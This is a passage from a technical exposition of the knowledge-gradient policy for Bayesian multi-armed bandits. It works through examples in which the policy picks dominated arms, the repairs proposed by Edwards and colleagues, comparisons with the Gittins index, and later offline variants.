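This does not follow from the value of having something left to learn alone. Yu proves that, for any horizon, replacing a familiar arm with a less familiar one of the same mean never lowers the best achievable total. But that result is about which arms are available, and it leaves open whether the learner should pull the less familiar arm now or later.

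Joshi (1975), in *A Conjecture of Berry Regarding A Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit*, announced a proof but later said it was wrong. In 2011, Yu listed the conjecture as open, in the version in which the less familiar of two arms with equal means is the one to try. Zhang and Wu (2023), in *On the Conjecture of Berry Regarding a Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit*, show that this version is equivalent to the full conjecture. If the means differ, one can add successes to the worse arm's record and remove failures until the means match. This only makes the worse arm more attractive, so if the better arm is still the right choice, it was the right choice before.

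Zhang and Wu prove the conjecture in two special cases. When each arm has one of two possible success rates, as in the example with 0.3 and 0.7, the arm with the higher mean is optimal regardless of the evidence counts. With Beta beliefs, their proof covers only a limited number of remaining pulls. The limit is one plus the ratio of the better arm's successes to its failures, counting those in the prior and rounding the ratio down. For an arm with nine successes and three failures, the limit is four pulls. If the better arm has a mean below 1/2, the proof covers only the last pull, when the greedy arm is obviously optimal.

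An older theorem of Berry's covers some of these other cases. Berry proved that an arm with at least as many successes as the other and no more failures is optimal for any number of pulls. So a learner should choose an arm in state (1, 3) over one in state (1, 4), since both have one success and the first has fewer failures. The theorem doesn't settle the choice between (2, 4) and (4, 9), where the dominating arm has fewer successes as well as fewer failures. Zhang and Wu's result covers that pair only for the last two pulls.

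A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no later proof of the conjecture. Dynamic programming can still show which arm is optimal for any particular pair of arms and number of pulls, if the problem is small enough to solve exactly.

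## How the knowledge gradient comes to pick a dominated action

In this example, two arms each give success or failure. Counting the prior, arm 1 has one success and two failures, so its state is (1, 3) and its posterior mean is 1/3. Arm 2 has one success and three failures, so its state is (1, 4) and its posterior mean is 1/4. Arm 1 dominates arm 2 because it has the higher mean and the smaller evidence count. KG still picks arm 2 unless the learner has only a few pulls left or discounts the future heavily.

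### The scores in the example

If the learner pulls arm 1 and succeeds, the arm's mean rises to 1/2 and the learner carries on with it. A failure lowers the mean to 1/4, which is only level with arm 2, so switching would gain nothing. Since neither result makes arm 2 the better choice, observing arm 1 has no KG value:

ν₁ = (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 1/4) − 1/3 = 0

If the learner pulls arm 2 and fails, the arm's mean drops to 1/5 and the learner goes back to arm 1. But a success, which has probability 1/4, would raise the mean to 2/5, and that is better than arm 1's 1/3. So

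ν₂ = 1/4 × (2/5 − 1/3) = 1/60.

The scores are therefore

Arm 1: 1/3

Arm 2: 1/4 + H/60

Arm 1's expected reward is 1/12 higher, but arm 2 has the higher KG score when H is above 5. This requires a discount factor above 5/6 over an unlimited horizon, or at least seven pulls left without discounting. At γ = 0.9, H is 9, and KG picks arm 2 because it scores 0.40 and arm 1 scores 0.33.

This choice is a mistake over both an infinite discounted horizon and a finite undiscounted one. Arm 1 has the higher Gittins index, which makes it optimal in the discounted case, and Berry's theorem shows that it is also optimal for any fixed number of undiscounted pulls.

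KG correctly compares the two plans it considers. One plan is to pull arm 1 once and then commit to whichever arm looks better, which at γ = 0.9 earns an expected discounted total of 3.33 successes. The other is to pull arm 2 once and then commit, which earns 3.40. But KG leaves out plans that keep learning after the first pull. For example, the learner could pull arm 1 and stay with it after a success, but after a failure try arm 2 once to see whether it is better before committing. That plan earns about 3.54.

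The next table shows how much KG misses by counting only one observation. Suppose the learner observes one arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the arm with the higher mean. Each figure is the expected gain per later pull over committing to arm 1 immediately.

| Number of observations | Gain from observing arm 1 | Gain from observing arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0167 |
| 2 | 0.0250 | 0.0167 |
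| 3 | 0.0333 | 0.0262 |
| 5 | 0.0357 | 0.0298 |
| Unlimited | 0.0573 | 0.0494 |

Arm 1 has a probability of 1/2 of failing twice in a row, which would lower its mean to 1/5 and make arm 2 the better choice. From the second observation on, arm 1 is more useful to observe, as expected of the arm with less evidence, but KG uses only the first row.

### Why good news counts for more than bad news

A result can change the learner's choice only if it is a bad result from the greedy arm, which already looks best, or a good result from another arm. KG therefore values the greedy arm by how far one bad result would lower its mean, and every other arm by how far one good result would raise its mean.

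With yes/no rewards, a success raises an arm's mean μ by (1 − μ)/(n + 1) and a failure lowers it by μ/(n + 1). Edwards and colleagues point out that a success therefore moves the mean further whenever the mean is below 1/2. In the example, a failure would lower arm 1's mean by 1/12, while a success would raise arm 2's mean by 3/20. KG considers the fall in arm 1's mean and the rise in arm 2's, so the change it considers is larger for arm 2 even though arm 2 has more evidence.

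Large movements are also rarer, and for any single arm the two effects cancel out on average. Arm 1's possible fall multiplied by its probability is 2/3 × 1/12, or about 0.056, and arm 2's possible rise multiplied by its probability is 1/4 × 3/20, or about 0.038. If that were the whole calculation, arm 1 would have the higher KG value.

But a change in a mean is a gain only to the extent that it exceeds the gap between the two means, which is 1/12 here. The learner has to subtract this gap whenever the useful result occurs, which has a probability of 2/3 for arm 1 and 1/4 for arm 2. The subtraction removes all of arm 1's 0.056, but it removes only about 0.021 from arm 2's value and leaves 1/60. Arm 2 keeps more of its value because its useful result is rarer and changes the mean by more.

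KG's choice between these two arms can also depend on a third arm. Suppose the learner can also pull an arm known to succeed 30% of the time. A failure on arm 1 would now make the known arm the best, so arm 1's KG value is 2/3 × (0.30 − 0.25), or 1/30, while arm 2's is still 1/60. At γ = 0.9, the scores are 0.63 for arm 1, 0.40 for arm 2 and 0.30 for the known arm, so KG correctly pulls arm 1. Adding an arm that KG doesn't pull has reversed its ranking of the other two. The Gittins index can't reverse a ranking this way because each arm's index depends only on that arm's own state.

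### The general result

Edwards and colleagues prove that the same error is possible for a whole class of rewards. They start from a lemma that states the earlier condition for a KG value of zero. Here min and max are the lowest and highest rewards an arm can give, and C is the highest posterior mean among the other arms.

- For a greedy arm, ν = 0 exactly when (Σ + min)/(n + 1) ≥ C.
- For any other arm, ν = 0 exactly when (Σ + max)/(n + 1) ≤ C.

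A greedy arm always has a positive knowledge-gradient (KG) value if rewards have no lower limit, and every other arm does if rewards have no upper limit.

The proof compares the learner's best option before and after the observation. After observing a greedy arm, the learner can choose between its new mean and C. The new mean equals the old one on average, so having C to fall back on adds value only if the new mean might drop below C. The lowest possible reward determines whether this can happen. For any other arm, C is already the best option, so the observation adds value only if the new mean might rise above C.

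The main theorem is that if rewards have a lower bound, KG picks a dominated arm for some combination of beliefs, discount factor and horizon. It covers independent arms with the same broad class of rewards and beliefs as Yu's theorems.

An arm's KG value doesn't depend on the remaining horizon, but H grows without limit as that horizon lengthens and the discount factor approaches 1. So if any arm has a positive KG value, KG will pick the arm with the largest one once H is large enough, however much expected reward that gives up. To prove the theorem, it is enough to find beliefs for which the dominating arm has a KG value of zero and the dominated arm has a positive one.

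It is easy to make the knowledge gradient (KG) pick a dominated action if rewards have no upper limit. The dominated arm then always has a positive KG value, and the only other condition is that the dominating arm would keep its lead after one reward of the lowest possible size.

If rewards also have an upper limit, Edwards and colleagues choose

Arm 1: Σ = max + 2 min, n = 3

Arm 2: Σ = max + 3 min, n = 4.

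It is as if the learner had seen the highest reward once on each arm, and the lowest reward twice on arm 1 and three times on arm 2. This is the central example when the rewards are 0 and 1. One more of the lowest reward on arm 1 would make the two records identical, so arm 1's KG value is zero. One more of the highest reward on arm 2 would raise its mean above arm 1's by a fifteenth of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, so arm 2's KG value is positive. If there are more arms, the proof gives them the same mean as arm 2 and at least as much evidence, so they don't affect the comparison.

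The lower limit doesn't have to be zero. Adding the same constant to every reward raises every arm's score by that constant and leaves the choice unchanged. A learner that earns 5 for a failure and 6 for a success would make the same mistake. In the yes/no case, the mistake depends on the means being near the bottom of the possible range.

The theorem shows that the error can occur, but not how often a learner would come to hold the beliefs that produce it. It also does not rule out the error when rewards have no lower limit, and Edwards and colleagues expect the error in that case too if very high rewards are considerably more likely than very low ones.

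### Waiting times and normal rewards

For an example in which rewards have no upper limit, suppose a factory is choosing between two ways of repairing a machine, and the reward is the number of hours the machine then runs. Running times follow an exponential distribution, so they are never negative but can occasionally be very long. Σ is the total running time so far and n is the number of runs, again with the prior included.

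Repair method 1 is in state (6, 2), with a mean of 3 hours, and method 2 is in state (6, 3), with a mean of 2 hours. Even if the machine broke down immediately after the next use of method 1, the mean for method 1 would only fall to 6/3 = 2 hours, equal to that of method 2. Observing method 1 therefore has no KG value.

Method 2 would look better than method 1 if the machine ran for more than 6 hours. The learner gives this a probability of 1/16. If it happened, method 2's new mean would on average be one hour above method 1's, so the KG value of method 2 is 1/16 of an hour. Method 1's expected running time is one hour longer than method 2's, so KG picks method 2 when H is above 16. This requires a discount factor above about 0.94 or, without discounting, at least 18 repairs to go.

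Ryzhov and Powell noticed in 2011 that KG values can be zero with exponential rewards but, according to Edwards and colleagues, did not appear to recognise that this can lead to dominated actions. Zi Ding and Ryzhov later showed that the offline version can do even worse and never measure the greedy arm. The online version eventually returns to the greedy arm, because the other arm's KG value tends towards zero.

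The greedy arm can be at a disadvantage even when its KG value is positive. If an immediate breakdown would leave method 1 slightly behind method 2, method 1's KG value is positive but can still be too low compared with those of the other arms. The same bias can make KG pick the wrong arm when neither arm dominates the other.

KG does not pick dominated arms when rewards are normal, because an arm's next posterior mean is equally likely to rise or fall by any given amount. It therefore makes no difference that KG considers a rise for one arm and a fall for the other. With two arms, the earlier formula for normally distributed changes gives both KG values. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the change in an arm's mean has a standard deviation of σ = 1/√[n(n + 1)]. An arm with less evidence has a larger σ and therefore a higher KG value. For normal arms with the same means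 and evidence counts as in the central example, ν is about 0.078 for arm 1 and 0.054 for arm 2, so KG picks arm 1 at every horizon.

A rough calculation connects these cases. Suppose both arms have plenty of evidence, in almost equal amounts, and their means are nearly the same. Widening the gap between the means by a small amount lowers the greedy arm's KG value by that amount times the chance of a below-average reward. It lowers the other arm's KG value by the same amount times the chance of an above-average reward. If below-average rewards are more common, the greedy arm loses more, and the resulting difference in KG values is approximately

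ν₂ − ν₁ ≈ (μ₁ − μ₂) × (chance of a below-average reward − chance of an above-average reward).

KG picks the worse arm when H times this difference exceeds μ₁ − μ₂, so H must exceed one divided by the difference between the two chances.

| Type of reward | Chance below average | Chance above average | H needed for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, mean 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | about 1.02 |
| Yes/no, mean 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | about 2 |
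| Exponential | 0.63 | 0.37 | about 3.8 |
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.50 | no error |

The error is easiest to produce when most results are slightly disappointing and a few are very good.

### Leaving an arm after a success

In the central example at γ = 0.9, KG pulls arm 2 first. If the pull fails, arm 2 moves to the state (1, 5). A success on the next pull would then only raise arm 2's mean to equal arm 1's, so KG switches to arm 1.

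If the pull succeeds, arm 2 moves to (2, 5), which raises its mean to 2/5 and makes it the greedy arm. Its KG value is then zero, because a failure on the next pull would lower its mean only to 1/3, equal to arm 1's. Arm 1 has a 1/3 chance of rising to 1/2, which gives it a KG value of 1/30. The scores are 0.40 for arm 2 and 0.63 for arm 1, so KG picks arm 1 after a success as well.

KG gives arm 2 the higher score because a success would make it the best arm to pull from then on. But after that success, KG switches away from arm 2 on the next pull. At γ = 0.9, arm 2's Gittins index is then about 0.516 and arm 1's is still 0.500, so the learner should stay with arm 2.

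This breaks the stay-on-a-winner rule, which Yu extends to other rewards when the result is good enough. Edwards and colleagues generalise the example by showing that, for any rewards with an upper and a lower limit, KG can pick an arm, receive the highest possible reward and then switch.

With normally distributed rewards, KG avoids dominated actions, but it can still abandon an arm too early. A learner that follows the Gittins index keeps pulling an arm while the arm's index stays above its value when the learner started pulling it. Edwards and colleagues show that KG breaks this rule at γ = 0.95. Suppose arm 1 has an evidence count of 1, and arm 2 has an evidence count of 2 and a higher mean. For some gaps between the means, KG overestimates the benefit of exploring arm 1 and pulls it when it should pull arm 2. A moderately good result can then raise arm 1's index while leaving its mean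 below arm 2's. The two arms now have equal evidence and so equal KG values, and KG switches to arm 2 because its mean is higher.

The dominated action in the central example can also recur. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the first ten pulls all fail, which has a probability of 1/9 under the learner's beliefs. KG then pulls the arms in the order

2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2.

Six of the ten pulls go to arm 2, which arm 1 dominates each time. A learner using the Gittins index would start with arm 1 and, as long as every pull failed, would never pull the arm with more failures.

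### No error when the future counts for little

KG cannot pick a dominated arm over the arm that dominates it if H is 1 or less. A short derivation shows this for all the reward types in Yu's class.

Suppose arm 1 dominates arm 2, and there are no other arms. Let x be any number. Then

max(x, μ₁) ≤ max(x, μ₂) + (μ₁ − μ₂),

because improving the fallback option from μ₂ to μ₁ cannot improve the better of two options by more than that difference. Now let x be arm 2's posterior mean after one more observation. On average, the left side is the learner's best option after observing arm 2.

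The next step is to replace arm 2's new mean on the right side with arm 1's. Yu's proofs show that this cannot lower the average. With equal evidence, the arm with the higher mean tends to give higher rewards. With equal means, the next observation moves the mean more widely for the arm with less evidence, and a learner with a fallback benefits from wider movements. After the replacement, the first term on the right is the learner's expected best option after observing arm 1. Subtracting the current highest mean from both sides gives

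ν₂ ≤ ν₁ + (μ₁ − μ₂).

Putting this into the scores gives

(μ₁ + Hν₁) − (μ₂ + Hν₂) ≥ (μ₁ − μ₂)(1 − H).

When H ≤ 1, the right side is zero or more, so arm 2 cannot have the higher score. This condition holds for every discount factor up to 1/2 over an unlimited horizon, and for the last two pulls when there is no discounting.

The result also holds with more arms. If arm 1 is greedy, a further arm can only improve the learner's fallback when arm 1 does badly, so it can raise arm 1's KG value but not arm 2's. If another arm is greedy, sampling arm 1 or arm 2 helps only if its estimated mean rises above the greedy arm's. Arm 1 has a higher mean than arm 2 and its estimate can move more, so its KG value is at least as high and its score is higher at any horizon. KG can therefore pick a dominated arm only if the arm that dominates it is greedy.

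### No error when success is common

For yes/no rewards, the error also requires the two posterior means to add up to less than 1. If the arms have the same evidence count n and both KG values are positive, then

ν₁ = (1 − μ₁) × [μ₁/(n + 1) − (μ₁ − μ₂)]

ν₂ = μ₂ × [(1 − μ₂)/(n + 1) − (μ₁ − μ₂)].

Each line multiplies the chance of a useful result by how far that result would carry the mean past the other arm's. Subtracting one line from the other and simplifying gives

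ν₂ − ν₁ = (μ₁ − μ₂)(1 − μ₁ − μ₂) × n/(n + 1).

If the means add up to 1 or more, the right side is zero or negative, so arm 1's KG value is at least as high as arm 2's. Where a bracket is negative, the true KG value is zero, but this replacement cannot put arm 2 ahead. A dominated arm has more evidence than the arm that dominates it, and extra evidence only lowers ν₂, because a success then raises arm 2's mean by less. Arm 1 also has the higher expected reward, so its score is higher.

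Two arms that each succeed more than half the time therefore cannot produce the error, and neither can two arms with means of 0.7 and 0.4. The same holds for two procedures that almost always work, provided their rare accidents count as failures in the reward.

### Rare success makes the error easy

When success is rare, the error needs much less of a future. Suppose both arms have the same Σ, and arm 2 has m more observations than arm 1, all of them failures. Edwards and colleagues show that KG picks arm 2 when

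n₁ > (m + 1)Σ and H > m(n₁ + m + 1)/[n₁ − (m + 1)Σ].

The first condition ensures that one success would put arm 2 ahead. The table applies the second condition to pairs with Σ = 1 and m = 1, starting with the central example.

| Evidence counts | Posterior means | H must be above | Discount factor above | Undiscounted pulls left, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.333 and 0.250 | 5 | 0.83 | 7 |
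| 5 and 6 | 0.200 and 0.167 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 4 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.100 and 0.091 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 100 and 101 | 0.0100 and 0.0099 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 3 |

In the last row, one more success on arm 2 would almost double its mean, from 0.0099 to 0.0196, while one more failure on arm 1 would only lower its mean to that of arm 2. The error then requires H to be just above 1.04, close to the limit of 1 below which it is impossible, so the error can occur with three undiscounted pulls left.

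Mistakes that can occur at such a small H lose little reward. In the last row, the two means differ by about 0.0001, so the learner loses one expected success in roughly 10,000 such pulls. When the arms differ more, KG picks the worse one only if H is larger. If arm 1 is in the state (1, 100) and arm 2 in the state (1, 110), arm 2's mean is 9% lower and H has to be above 12.5. If arm 2 is instead in the state (1, 150), its mean is a third lower and H has to be above 154. A learner with a few hundred undiscounted pulls left can still exceed that threshold, and KG would then prefer arm 2 even though it has two thirds of arm 1's expected reward and 50% more evidence.

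## What the error costs and which repairs remove it

A single dominated action loses little reward if the learner plays well afterwards. In the central example, with arm 1 in state (1, 3) and arm 2 in state (1, 4), suppose the learner pulls arm 2, ignores the result, and then plays as well as it could have from the start. If V is the best achievable expected total, the one-step delay reduces it by (1 − γ)V, but the extra pull earns 1/4 in expectation. A learner who knew both true success rates would average 5/12 per pull, so (1 − γ)V can't exceed 5/12. The mistake therefore loses at most 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6 of a success in expectation. At γ = 0.9, where V is at least 3.54, the loss is less than 5% of V.

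The losses add up because KG can repeat the mistake many times. Edwards and colleagues propose three variants of KG to prevent it.

### Three repairs

The simplest repair, non-dominated KG, excludes dominated arms and picks the arm with the highest KG score among the rest. At least one arm always remains, because no arm can dominate the greedy arm. In the central example, only arm 1 remains, so the learner pulls it even though its KG score is lower.

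Positive KG changes the scores instead. Ordinary KG values the greedy arm by its bad results and every other arm by its good ones, which is the source of the error. Positive KG uses good results for both. Arm 2 has to rise by more than 1/12, the gap between the means, before the rise counts, and positive KG sets arm 1 the same hurdle. Arm 1's mean must therefore pass 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. A success takes it to 1/2, so

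ν₁ = 1/3 × (1/2 − 5/12) = 1/36.

Arm 1's positive KG of 1/36 is larger than arm 2's 1/60. With H = 9, arm 1 scores 0.583 and arm 2 scores 0.400. The 1/36 is a correction that makes the two arms comparable. It isn't the value of any information, since a success on arm 1 would not change the learner's choice. When rewards are normally distributed, good and bad results are symmetric, so positive KG is identical to KG.

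For yes/no arms, we can check when positive KG works. Let d be the gap between the means. Arm 2 has a positive KG value only if 1 − μ₁ > n₂d, and arm 1 has a positive adjusted value only if 1 − μ₁ > (n₁ + 1)d. If arm 2 has at least one more whole observation than arm 1, the first condition implies the second. Arm 1's useful result is then also more likely than arm 2's and exceeds its threshold by at least as much, so arm 1 has the higher score. This covers every case in which the arms share a prior.

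Positive KG can pick a dominated arm if the priors differ by a fraction of an observation. Suppose arm 1 is in state (1.5, 2) and arm 2 in state (1.4, 2.1), with means of 0.75 and 0.67. A success would raise arm 1's mean exactly to its hurdle of 0.83, so its adjusted value is zero. At H = 9, positive KG scores the arms 0.75 and 0.81 and picks arm 2, which is dominated. Ordinary KG picks arm 1 because the means add up to more than 1. This exception probably matters little in practice, but anyone who needs a guarantee could combine the two repairs.

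### The KG-index

The third repair is closer to the Gittins index. It compares each arm with a sure payoff λ, but allows the learner only one observation before it has to commit to the arm or the payoff for good. The KG-index is the λ at which trying the arm brings no expected gain:

μ − λ + H × E[max(μ′ − λ, 0)] = 0,

where μ′ is the arm's mean after the observation and E denotes an average over the possible results. For arm 1 at H = 9, only a success would make the arm worth keeping, so

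(1/3 − λ) + 9 × 1/3 × (1/2 − λ) = 0,

which gives λ = 11/24, or 0.458. For arm 2,

(1/4 − λ) + 9 × 1/4 × (2/5 − λ) = 0,

which gives 0.354. The learner correctly picks arm 1.

The KG-index never ranks a dominated arm first. At any λ, a higher mean makes the left side of the equation larger, and less evidence never makes it smaller, for the reasons behind Yu's theorems. The left side falls as λ rises, so it reaches zero at a higher λ for the dominating arm. Unlike under KG, adding a third arm can't reverse the ranking of the first two, because other arms don't enter the equation.

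For yes/no rewards the equation has a simple solution. If μ⁺ is the arm's mean after one success, then

KG-index = (μ + Hμ × μ⁺)/(1 + Hμ).

This is a weighted average of the present mean and the mean after a success, so it always lies between them. The preprint by Edwards and colleagues also includes a closed form, but it gives 0.708 for arm 1, which can't be right because one success raises the arm's mean only to 0.5. Anyone implementing the rule should start from the defining equation.

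The next table gives the scores at γ = 0.9 for two pairs of beliefs. The first pair is the central example. In the second pair, arm 2 has one more success, which puts it in state (2, 5) and makes it the better choice.

| Rule | Arm 1 (1, 3) | Arm 2 (1, 4) | Arm 1 (1, 3) | Arm 2 (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.400 |
| Non-dominated KG | 0.333 | forbidden | 0.633 | 0.400 |
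| Positive KG | 0.583 | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.520 |
| KG-index | 0.458 | 0.354 | 0.458 | 0.478 |
| Gittins index | 0.500 | 0.380 | 0.500 | 0.516 |

All three repairs choose correctly in the first pair. In the second, arm 1 has a lower mean but also less evidence, so pulling it is not dominated and non-dominated KG allows it. Positive KG narrows the difference between the arms but does not reverse it. Only the KG-index chooses correctly in both pairs.

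### How much reward KG loses

Edwards and colleagues measured how much reward each rule loses at discount factors from 0.9 to 0.99. For two yes/no arms, they used value iteration, which solves a Bellman equation by applying it repeatedly until the values settle. For larger problems and other rewards, they ran 160,000 simulations of each problem. They drew the true rates from the learner's priors, so no rule suffered from a misleading prior. KG and non-dominated KG differ only in whether they allow dominated actions, so the gap between them measures the reward lost to those actions.

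Dominated actions accounted for a noticeable part of KG's loss when there were two arms with uniform priors, each starting in state (1, 2). They made almost no difference with ten such arms.

A short calculation helps explain the difference. With uniform priors, KG can't take a dominated action while any arm has a posterior mean of at least 1/2. One more success could raise an arm with a mean below 1/2 to at most 1/2, which would not put it ahead. Two arms with means of 1/2 or more can't produce the error because their means sum to at least 1. So the error can occur only when every arm has failed more often than it has succeeded. The chance that a single arm ever reaches that point, however long the learner pulls it, is ln 2, or about 69%. For two arms the chance is at most 48%, and for ten it is at most 2.6%.

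When success is rare, KG can choose dominated actions as early as the second pull. Suppose two arms both start in state (1, 5), with a mean of 0.2, and γ is 0.98, so that H is 49. The learner pulls one of them and it fails. The other arm now has less evidence and a higher mean, so a greedy learner would switch to it, but KG keeps pulling the failed arm until it has failed four times. Under these beliefs, the probability of four failures in a row is one half, and three of those four pulls are dominated actions.

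Having more arms protects less here than it does with uniform priors. With ten arms in state (1, 5), KG tries nine of them in turn if each one fails, which has a probability of 13%. It then goes back to the arms that have failed and, if they keep failing, makes 27 more pulls before trying the tenth.

Edwards and colleagues find the same effect in their experiments. As they made success rarer, KG's losses grew until it did worse than a greedy learner, which never explores on purpose. This is a serious failure for an exploration rule, because the experiments used a high discount factor, at which exploring should be very worthwhile. Non-dominated KG recovered much of the loss, which suggests that dominated actions were a main cause.

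They also tested exponential rewards, where non-dominated KG again improved on KG and positive KG did better still. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Bayes Sequential Decision Problems*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same research, Edwards (2016) explains that positive KG also corrects errors other than dominated actions.

Avoiding KG doesn't necessarily avoid dominated actions. Thompson sampling, a popular alternative, draws a random success rate for each arm from the learner's beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the central example it picks arm 2 with probability 2/5, whatever the discount factor. On that pull it gives up 1/30 of a success on average compared with the greedy arm. Edwards reports that this much random exploration does badly when the horizon is short, because the learner gives up reward for information it has little time to use. Unlike KG, though,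 Thompson sampling never permanently stops trying an arm.

### What the repairs leave

A learner using any of these repairs still looks only one observation ahead, which makes it too greedy when the discount factor γ is high. Edwards and colleagues find that errors from this greediness make up a growing share of KG's loss as γ rises, and non-dominated KG does not correct them. The KG-index's relative performance also declines at high γ.

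This happens because the formula for the KG-index limits an arm's index to its mean after one more success, however long the future. For an arm in state (1, 3), that limit is 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the KG-index and the Gittins index are fairly close, at 0.458 and 0.500. At γ = 0.99, the KG-index rises only to 0.495, while the Gittins index rises to about 0.70. The learner should then try this arm over one known to succeed 60% of the time, but it never will under either the KG-index or ordinary KG.

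The choice of repair depends on the horizon. When the horizon is fairly short, the KG-index removes dominated actions and comes close to the optimal ranking with little computation. When it is long, a learner with independent arms does better by computing the Gittins index itself. Edwards has published software that does this for yes/no and normally distributed rewards.

### Normal rewards and the claims made for KG

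Much of KG's good reputation comes from problems with normal rewards, where dominated actions don't occur. *The Exploration vs Exploitation Trade-Off in Bandit Problems* (Yahyaa and Manderick, 2012) compares KG with several other rules on problems with 2, 5, 10 and 50 independent arms. It concludes that KG is always at least as good as its best competitors and clearly better when there are many arms or very noisy rewards. That is a little stronger than the results support, since the paper names interval estimation as the best rule in one of the four comparisons it plots. More importantly, the "Gittins index" it tested was an approximation with a tuned parameter, so KG did not beat the optimal rule.

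The same caution applies to the first tests of online KG by Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier. KG narrowly beat Chick and Gans's approximation to the Gittins index there, but that approximation is a weak benchmark. Edwards tested it against the exact index on ten normal arms. With γ = 0.9 and very precise observations, it lost more than 38% of the optimal reward, about as much as a purely greedy policy. It improved on an older approximation by Brezzi and Lai mainly for arms with a lot of evidence, but discounting makes the early pulls matter most, when every arm has little evidence.

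KG and the KG-index did well in these tests when observations were precise. The learner gets most of the information it needs from one precise observation, so looking one step ahead is nearly enough. Both did worst at moderate precision, where settling a question takes several observations but is still feasible. When observations are so noisy that learning takes a very long time, exploring is hardly worthwhile and a greedy learner does well.

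KG's main fault with normal rewards is that it sometimes explores too much. In one example, two arms have evidence counts of 1 and 2, the better-known arm has the higher mean, and rewards are measured in units of their standard deviation. At γ = 0.95, exploring the lesser-known arm is worthwhile only if its mean is within about 0.36 of the other's. KG explores it for gaps of up to about 0.80. The KG-index explores it for gaps of up to about 0.35, which is very close to the correct limit.

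This over-exploration makes KG abandon an arm whose Gittins index has just risen. Edwards calls a rule "index consistent" if it avoids this error, and proves that KG and both approximations to the Gittins index are not index consistent.

The thesis also gives a condition that rules out both faults. It applies to rules that score a normal arm by its mean plus a learning bonus that depends only on the evidence count. Such a rule never over-explores and is index consistent if it never favours the less familiar of two arms by more than the Gittins index does, and never favours the more familiar one. Edwards conjectures from extensive calculations that the KG-index meets this condition, but does not prove it. The figures of 0.35 and 0.36 above fit the conjecture.

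KG performs better when the number of pulls is fixed and rewards are undiscounted, a setting in which the Gittins index is no longer optimal. On problems with ten normal arms and up to 400 pulls, Edwards found little difference between KG, the KG-index and an adapted version of the Brezzi–Lai approximation at a typical noise level. KG slightly outperformed the KG-index from 60 pulls upwards.

### Correlated arms

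KG's ability to use correlated beliefs seems a more secure advantage, since the Gittins index has to treat every arm as separate. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier presented it as a major strength of the online rule, though their experimental results were mixed. Edwards tested it directly with ten normal arms in a row. The correlation between arms i and j was

exp(−λ(i − j)²),

with λ here controlling how fast it falls with distance. At the lowest setting, λ = 0.05, neighbouring arms had a correlation of 0.95 and arms five places apart 0.29. At the highest, λ = 1, neighbours had a correlation of 0.37 and other pairs almost none.

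Edwards ran two versions of KG. The full version accounted for the correlations when calculating each KG value, while the other calculated KG values as if the arms were independent. Both updated beliefs correctly after each observation, so every pull also gave information about neighbouring arms.

Over 40,000 runs at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, the full version did clearly worse than the simpler one, which ignored correlations when choosing an arm. The Gittins index also ignored them when choosing, and it did better than every other rule in the test. Learners that ignored correlations when updating their beliefs did much worse, so most of the benefit of correlated beliefs seems to come from learning from each result rather than from choosing the next arm.

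Edwards has no definite explanation for the poor result of full KG. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik found in 2009 that accounting for correlations helps offline, but this benefit apparently doesn't carry over to the online problem. The comparison is hard to interpret partly because two errors can offset each other. If a rule explores too much, any change that makes it greedier may improve its results, whether or not the change handles correlations better.

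Full KG is also slow, with computing time per choice that grows roughly as k² log k with the number of arms k, compared with k for the simpler version. This limited the test to ten arms, and using correlations might help more when one pull gives information about hundreds. The experiment is therefore evidence against using full KG on small online problems, where it takes longer to compute and earns less reward, but it doesn't show whether full KG is worth using on large ones.

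### Later remedies

Research since then has mostly tried to fix KG's short-sightedness in offline problems. *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) studies how to find the best of several arms with normally distributed rewards, using a fixed number of samples. KG eventually finds the best arm, but so does sampling every arm equally. The paper proves that under KG the chance of a wrong final choice falls more slowly than it could, because KG samples the best arm too little and the others too much.

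They keep the one-step lookahead but change the goal. KG looks for the largest expected rise in the mean of the arm it would select. Improved KG looks for the largest rise in the probability of selecting the right arm. It approximates the chance that another arm is really better than the current favourite by

exp[−(difference in means)²/(2 × sum of the two posterior variances)],

adds this up over all the other arms, and takes the sample that would reduce the total most. An observation that only makes the learner surer of its favourite now has value, whereas under KG it would count for nothing. Yang and colleagues prove that no method can make the chance of a wrong choice fall at a faster exponential rate.

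By their formulas, with ten equally noisy arms, one best and nine equally inferior, KG ends up giving each arm 10% of the samples. Improved KG gives the best arm 25%, because every comparison involves it. In the long run, improved KG needs about a fifth fewer samples than KG to reach the same chance of error. The result doesn't transfer directly to online problems, where the learner earns rewards from every pull and already has a reason to favour the best arm.

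For yes/no evaluations, Goldberger and Rudi replace KG in all but the final rounds. In the simpler form of their rule, they set a quality threshold q that k items, the number to be selected, are expected to exceed, and then add up the expected errors on either side of it:

(expected shortfall below q of each selected item) + (expected excess above q of each other item).

They choose the evaluation expected to reduce this total most for its cost, by narrowing the uncertainty about items near the threshold. Suppose a selected item's estimated quality is half a standard deviation above q, so that its expected shortfall is about 0.20 standard deviations. Evaluations that halved the variance would reduce the expected shortfall to 0.10, even if the estimate stayed the same. KG assigns no value to this reduction because the selection would not change.

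The two researchers compared their method with two versions of KG in 24 simulated settings. When KG got stuck, the first version chose at random and the second used the new rule. The first version's final loss was always higher, by between 4% and 701%. The full method, which switches to KG only near the end, beat the second version in 23 settings, and in 16 of those the second version's loss was more than 30% higher. So getting stuck is only part of KG's problem. Even when some evaluation has a positive KG value, choosing the one with the most immediate benefit can leave the learner less well informed later.

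For much of the first part of the budget, the new rule makes worse selections than the better KG version, and it overtakes KG only later. With very small budgets, of about one rating per item, KG does as well or better. The new rule can also perform worse when its assumptions about the evaluators are badly wrong. In two of the larger settings, when evaluators were much more accurate than assumed, its loss was 41% and 74% higher than with the correct assumptions.

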